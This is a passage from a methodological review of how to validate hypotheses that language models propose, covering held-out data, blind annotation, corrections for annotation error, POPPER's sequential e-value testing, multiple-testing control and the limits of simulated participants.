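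Modarressi, Spiess and Venugopal (2025), in *Causal Inference on Outcomes Learned from Text*, propose a practical way to enforce the data split and the freeze on hypotheses. Their method finds themes that differ between two groups of texts, such as those written by people who attended a job-training programme and those written by a control group. A third party withholds the test data. The analyst works freely on the rest, and may drop, reword or add themes after reading the model's proposals. Once the analyst has publicly committed to a list of themes, the third party releases the test data and certifies the result.

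They prefer this to preregistering the whole analysis before anyone sees any data. A language model may give different output on a second run, or its developer may change it, so even a fully specified analysis may not be repeatable. A rigid plan would also prevent experts from discarding themes that are true but useless, such as that people who attended job training mention it more often.

### Who may know what

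The steps involve three roles, which need different information.

| Role | What they need | What to hide from them |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer | Items and judgments from the first part of the data | All judgments in the other two parts, and any published findings based on them |
| Annotator | Single items and a definition of the feature | The judgments, the predicted direction, and the labelled examples behind the hypothesis |
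| Analyst | The annotator's marks and the frozen plan | The test judgments, until the plan is frozen |

Some proposers can work with less information. The model in HypotheSAEs, for example, described features without knowing which headlines won. An annotator has to know the feature's definition, but researchers can mix it with the definitions of a dozen irrelevant features so that the annotator can't tell which one matters. The analyst can write and debug the code on shuffled judgments, then run it once on the real ones.

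Separating the roles only works if a different person fills each one. A single conversation with a language model should count as one person, because whatever the model was given as proposer is still in its context when it annotates.

### Three ways for information to leak

The most familiar leak is reusing the test data. Each time a researcher rewords a failed hypothesis and tests it on the same data, it has another chance to pass by luck. Reuse can also happen across teams. If a researcher picks a method because it did well in several papers that tested hypotheses on the same public headlines, those headlines are no longer fully held out for the new study.

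A language model can cause the same problem if it has read a dataset's published findings. Earlier researchers may have searched all of the data, including the part now set aside for testing, and published whatever was significant. A model that repeats one of those findings is proposing a hypothesis that those researchers selected partly using the test data. The hypothesis may be true, but passing the test again adds almost no evidence.

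Modarressi and colleagues avoided this by creating new labels. A team member sorted 200 abstracts of econometrics papers by whether they matched that person's own research interests. The abstracts may have been in the model's training data, but the sorting could not have been. For human judgments, the equivalent is to collect new ratings of old texts. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) recommends using either models with documented training data or material from after a model's training cutoff. An easy extra check is to give the model only the dataset's name and ask for hypotheses. Any it proposes from the name alone need testing on new data.

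The third leak is an annotator that can infer the outcome, and the study of abstracts seems to contain an example. Gemini 1.5 Pro read 100 abstracts with their group labels and proposed five themes. It also described group A, the abstracts that matched the team member's interests, as often microeconomic. In the same conversation, it then scored the other 100 abstracts without their labels, but removing the labels did not hide the groups very well. When the team asked a separate copy of the model to guess the labels, it was right 86% of the time, compared with 71% for always guessing the larger group.

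Another team member scored the same 100 abstracts. The table shows the average scores for microeconomic content, from 0 to 3.

| Scored by | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| Person | 0.55 | 0.89 |

The model and the person agreed on the direction of the difference between the groups for four of the five themes. For the fifth, "microeconomic context", the model's scores supported its own description and the person's scores pointed the other way. Neither difference is large compared with its margin of error, and the term is vague enough that the two may have understood it differently. Still, their average scores matched for group A and were far apart for group B, so the disagreement depended on the group label, which the annotator was not supposed to know.

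Researchers can reduce this risk by using an annotator that has seen no labelled examples. They can also ask it to guess the outcomes. If it guesses well, they should compare its annotations with human annotations before trusting it.

### What annotation errors do to an effect

Blind annotators still make mistakes. Sensitivity is how often an annotator marks items that have the feature, and specificity is how often the annotator leaves items without it unmarked. Suppose 500 of 1,000 answers are confident, sensitivity is 0.8 and specificity is 0.9. The annotator marks 400 of the 500 confident answers and 50 of the other 500.

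Of the 450 marked answers, 400 (89%) really are confident. Of the 550 unmarked answers, 100 (18%) are. If confidence raises the chance of winning by 10 percentage points and the errors have nothing to do with which answer won, the apparent effect is

$$10\times\left(\frac{400}{450}-\frac{100}{550}\right)\approx 7.1 \text{ points}.$$

The loss is much larger for rare features. If only 50 of the 1,000 answers are confident, the same annotator correctly marks 40 of them but also marks 95 others. Most of the marks are then wrong, and the apparent effect falls to 2.8 points. A real driver can therefore fail a test because the annotator is poor at recognising it.

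Annotation errors unrelated to the outcome shrink an effect but can't create one, whereas errors related to the outcome can. For example, if confidence makes no difference but the annotator is a little too ready to see it in winning answers, confidence will seem to help answers win.

| Answers | Number | Marked as confident |
|---|---|---|
| Confident, won | 500 | 450 |
| Confident, lost | 500 | 350 |
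| Not confident, won | 500 | 75 |
| Not confident, lost | 500 | 25 |

Overall, sensitivity is still 0.8 and specificity 0.9. But 525 of the 900 marked answers won (58%), compared with 475 of the 1,100 unmarked ones (43%). The annotator's errors have produced a 15-point effect where none exists, and a larger sample would only make it look more certain. High accuracy offers little protection. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which labels that were 90% accurate led to estimates off by about 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

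Modarressi and colleagues also warn that a model asked to mark texts about cars might mark texts about boats. The test could then establish a real difference between two groups of texts and attribute it to the wrong thing. They conclude that people have to do at least some of the marking, and use a standard statistical correction that needs human labels for only a random subsample. For winning and losing answers, it is

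$$\text{corrected gap}=\text{machine gap}-(\text{machine error}_{\text{won}}-\text{machine error}_{\text{lost}}).$$

The gap is the difference between winners and losers in how often they have the feature, and the machine error is how much more often the model marks the feature than people do. In the invented data, the model marks 52.5% of winners and 37.5% of losers, a gap of 15 points. Suppose people label 200 random winners and 200 random losers and find that half of each group are confident. The model has marked 105 of those winners and 75 of those losers, so its errors are +2.5 and −12.5 points. The corrected gap is 15 − (2.5 + 12.5) = 0. In a real subsample, the corrected gap would be slightly off zero by chance.

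The correction works however bad the model is, but a worse model makes the result less precise. Each extra human label adds less precision than the last, so researchers can stop when the gain no longer justifies the cost. The subsample's labelers also have to be blind to the outcomes, because the formula treats their labels as correct. If they too read confidence into the winners, the correction will not remove the false effect.

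Modarressi and colleagues consider trials in which researchers randomly assign a treatment and the text is the outcome. With chatbot answers, the text is instead the possible cause of the judgment, so the corrected gap is still only an association.

### Combining several tests of one hypothesis

A researcher who tests the same hypothesis several times may want to stop once the evidence is strong enough. This is risky with ordinary p-values, which give the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no effect. If a hypothesis is false, someone who runs up to five independent tests and stops at the first p-value below 0.1 will accept it 41% of the time.

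Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, address this with a system called POPPER, after the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that scientists should try to refute their hypotheses. One language model works out something that should be observable if the hypothesis is true and designs a test of it. This model sees the names of the available tables and columns but none of the data. A second model writes and runs the analysis, which yields a p-value. POPPER then converts the p-value into an e-value:

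$$e=\kappa\,p^{\kappa-1},\qquad 0<\kappa<1.$$

If *κ* is 1/2, the e-value is 1/(2√*p*), so a p-value of 0.01 gives an e-value of 5 and a p-value of 1 gives 0.5. If there is no effect, e-values average at most 1, and so do products of e-values from successive tests.

POPPER multiplies the e-values and accepts the hypothesis if the product reaches 10, which keeps the chance of accepting a false hypothesis at or below 10%. This works like betting against the claim that there is no effect. A gambler who starts with one dollar and makes only fair bets has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching ten dollars, no matter how they decide when to stop.

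In one published example, POPPER tested the hypothesis that the gene ZAP70 regulates production of interleukin-2, an immune protein. The first test gave a p-value of 1 and an e-value of 0.5. The second gave a p-value of 0.0088, which raised the product of the e-values to 2.67. The third has no recorded p-value, but the final product implies that this test halved the running product, as a p-value of 1 would. The fourth gave a p-value of 0.00047 and raised the product to 30.78, so POPPER stopped and accepted the hypothesis.

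To measure the error rate, Huang and colleagues shuffled the columns of each dataset, which made every hypothesis about them false.

| Hypotheses | False ones accepted (target 10%) | True ones accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Six fields, including sociology and economics | 10.3% | 63.8% |
| Genes and interleukin-2 | 8.2% | 58.0% |
| Genes and interferon-gamma | 8.5% | 59.1% |

The first error rate is slightly above the target, but well within the variation between runs. These rates depend on how well the models perform. POPPER checks that each proposed test is relevant to the main hypothesis. Without this check, the error rates for the two sets of gene hypotheses rose to 34% and 30%. With Claude Haiku 3.5, a weaker model than the one used for the main results, the error rate for interleukin-2 was 78%.

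The mathematical guarantee assumes that if the main hypothesis is false, none of the tests has an effect to detect. Confounding breaks this assumption. If confident answers win only because they are longer, a test of whether they win more often will keep succeeding, and POPPER will combine the results into very strong evidence for the false claim that confidence drives the wins. The measured error rates don't cover this case, because shuffling a column also breaks its link to any confounders. For hypotheses about what drives judgments, e-values are useful for combining tests that a factor only correlated with them would fail, such as several experiments with counterfactual pairs.

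### Testing thousands of features at once

POPPER limits the probability of accepting a false hypothesis, but only for each hypothesis separately. If a researcher gave it 100 false hypotheses, it could accept about ten. The Bonferroni correction would deal with this, but it becomes very strict when a method tests thousands of features.

Carlson, in a draft revised in November 2026, tests around 10,000 features together. They come from a sparse autoencoder that someone else has already trained on other text. Because the list is fixed before the researcher looks at the new data, the researcher does not need to set aside part of that data for choosing features. The researcher then decides what kind of error to tolerate. One option limits the chance of making *k* or more false discoveries. Another limits the chance that the proportion of discoveries that are false exceeds some figure, such as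 10%.

A simple version of the first option shows why it is less strict. With 10,000 features, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/10,000, or 0.000005. If the researcher can accept up to nine false discoveries, the threshold can be ten times higher. The expected number of false discoveries is then at most 10,000 × 0.00005 = 0.5, so the chance of ten or more is at most 0.5/10, or 5%. Carlson's procedure improves on this by estimating how the features vary together.

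The features have no names during the test. A language model then describes only the ones that pass, and Carlson checks each description on texts that the model didn't use to write it. In the steps above, the wording comes before the test. Because the description comes afterward here, a significant result supports only the numerical feature, and the evidence for the description comes from the separate check.

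An automatic procedure leaves researchers with fewer of the choices that worry Carlson, and others can repeat it in about an hour on one rented processor. Modarressi and colleagues, however, want experts to edit the themes. This editing is harmless as long as researchers withhold the test data until the editing is done, so the disagreement is partly about whether they can be trusted to do so. Neither approach deals with unmeasured confounders, nor do the within-group comparisons of Xu and colleagues.

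### When simulated participants can replace people

Recruiting new people is often the most expensive step, so researchers increasingly prompt language models to answer as participants would. Hullman and colleagues argue that these simulated participants can replace people in exploratory work, but can only supplement them in a study meant to confirm a hypothesis.

In exploratory work, researchers can use a simulation to find confusing instructions, test the analysis code or help rank several designs. Errors in the simulation waste some effort but don't become findings, because people still take part in the final test. Jagadish and colleagues similarly suggest running AutoCog's early searches on a model of human behaviour and reserving real participants for the theories that survive. They note that the model's usefulness depends on how faithfully it captures people's behaviour in that task.

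Even as a filter, simulation may not help much. Hullman and colleagues describe a replication of 156 experiments from psychology and management in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. If a filter had both rates and 10 of 100 hypotheses were true, about 8 true hypotheses and 75 false ones would pass, so still only about 10% of those that passed would be true. A researcher can't assume that a real filter would do better, but it could, because the two rates are the highest for any model and an effect that was not significant in people may still exist.

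A filter can also discard true hypotheses. If people favour the stockings on the right but the simulated shoppers do not, the simulation will count against the true hypothesis that position affects people's choices.

Researchers could use simulated participants alone in a confirmatory study only if two conditions held. First, the model must not have been trained on the experiment or similar ones, or its accuracy on known studies will overstate its accuracy on new ones. Second, its errors must be unrelated to what the study compares. If a model slightly overestimates how much people like confident answers and slightly underestimates how much they like hesitant ones, the simulation will show a false effect even if the model's errors average to zero. Checking the second condition requires human responses to the same experiment, and a researcher with enough of those would have little need for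 the simulation.

The remaining option is to combine human and simulated responses. Researchers collect responses from some people, simulate responses for those people and many others, and correct the model's errors by comparing the real and simulated responses of the people who have both, much as human labels are used to correct a model's annotations. The estimates are valid even if the model is biased, as long as the human and simulated participants represent the same population and the human sample is large enough.

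So far, simulated responses have only slightly reduced the need for human data. In a study of moral dilemmas that Hullman and colleagues cite, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones gave at most the precision of 11,275 human decisions. Better models may improve on this, but people's answers to the same question vary from one occasion to the next, which limits how well any model can predict them.

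### Keeping leads that have not passed

A reasonable objection is that strict testing discards useful ideas. POPPER accepted only about 60% of the true hypotheses it examined, and a true hypothesis can fail at several other steps of the full procedure. Ludwig and Mullainathan might never have published their finding about heavy faces if they had needed an experiment on real judges first, which would have left other researchers no chance to test it.

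Researchers can publish both kinds of result if they label them separately. Hullman and colleagues distinguish confirmatory research, which tests a hypothesis that a theory implies, from discovery-oriented research, which searches a large space of possible effects. Before testing, any given hypothesis in a discovery-oriented search is probably false, so a promising result is a reason to run a study but not yet a finding. A list of exploratory results could give each hypothesis with its estimated effect, margin of error and the last validation step it passed.

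The next step after a failure also depends on its cause. If annotators disagreed about which answers were confident, researchers should define the hypothesis more clearly and test it again on new data. If a large experiment with good counterfactual pairs found an effect very close to zero, they should drop the hypothesis, at least for those people and that setting.

However, people tend to drop the labels when they repeat someone else's result. A careful "predicts" in one article can become "affects" in the next, as happened with the mugshots. Recording what became of each lead would help. Hullman and colleagues suggest that laboratories report how they used simulations during exploration alongside the final results from people, which would show how often such leads turn out to be right.

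How much testing a hypothesis needs also depends on its intended use. An editor can try an unconfirmed idea about headlines tomorrow, because a bad headline loses only a few clicks and the editor will see the mistake in the next A/B test. A developer who builds a similar idea into a reward model may change millions of answers before anyone notices a problem, and so should first wait for an experiment that changes the feature in question.
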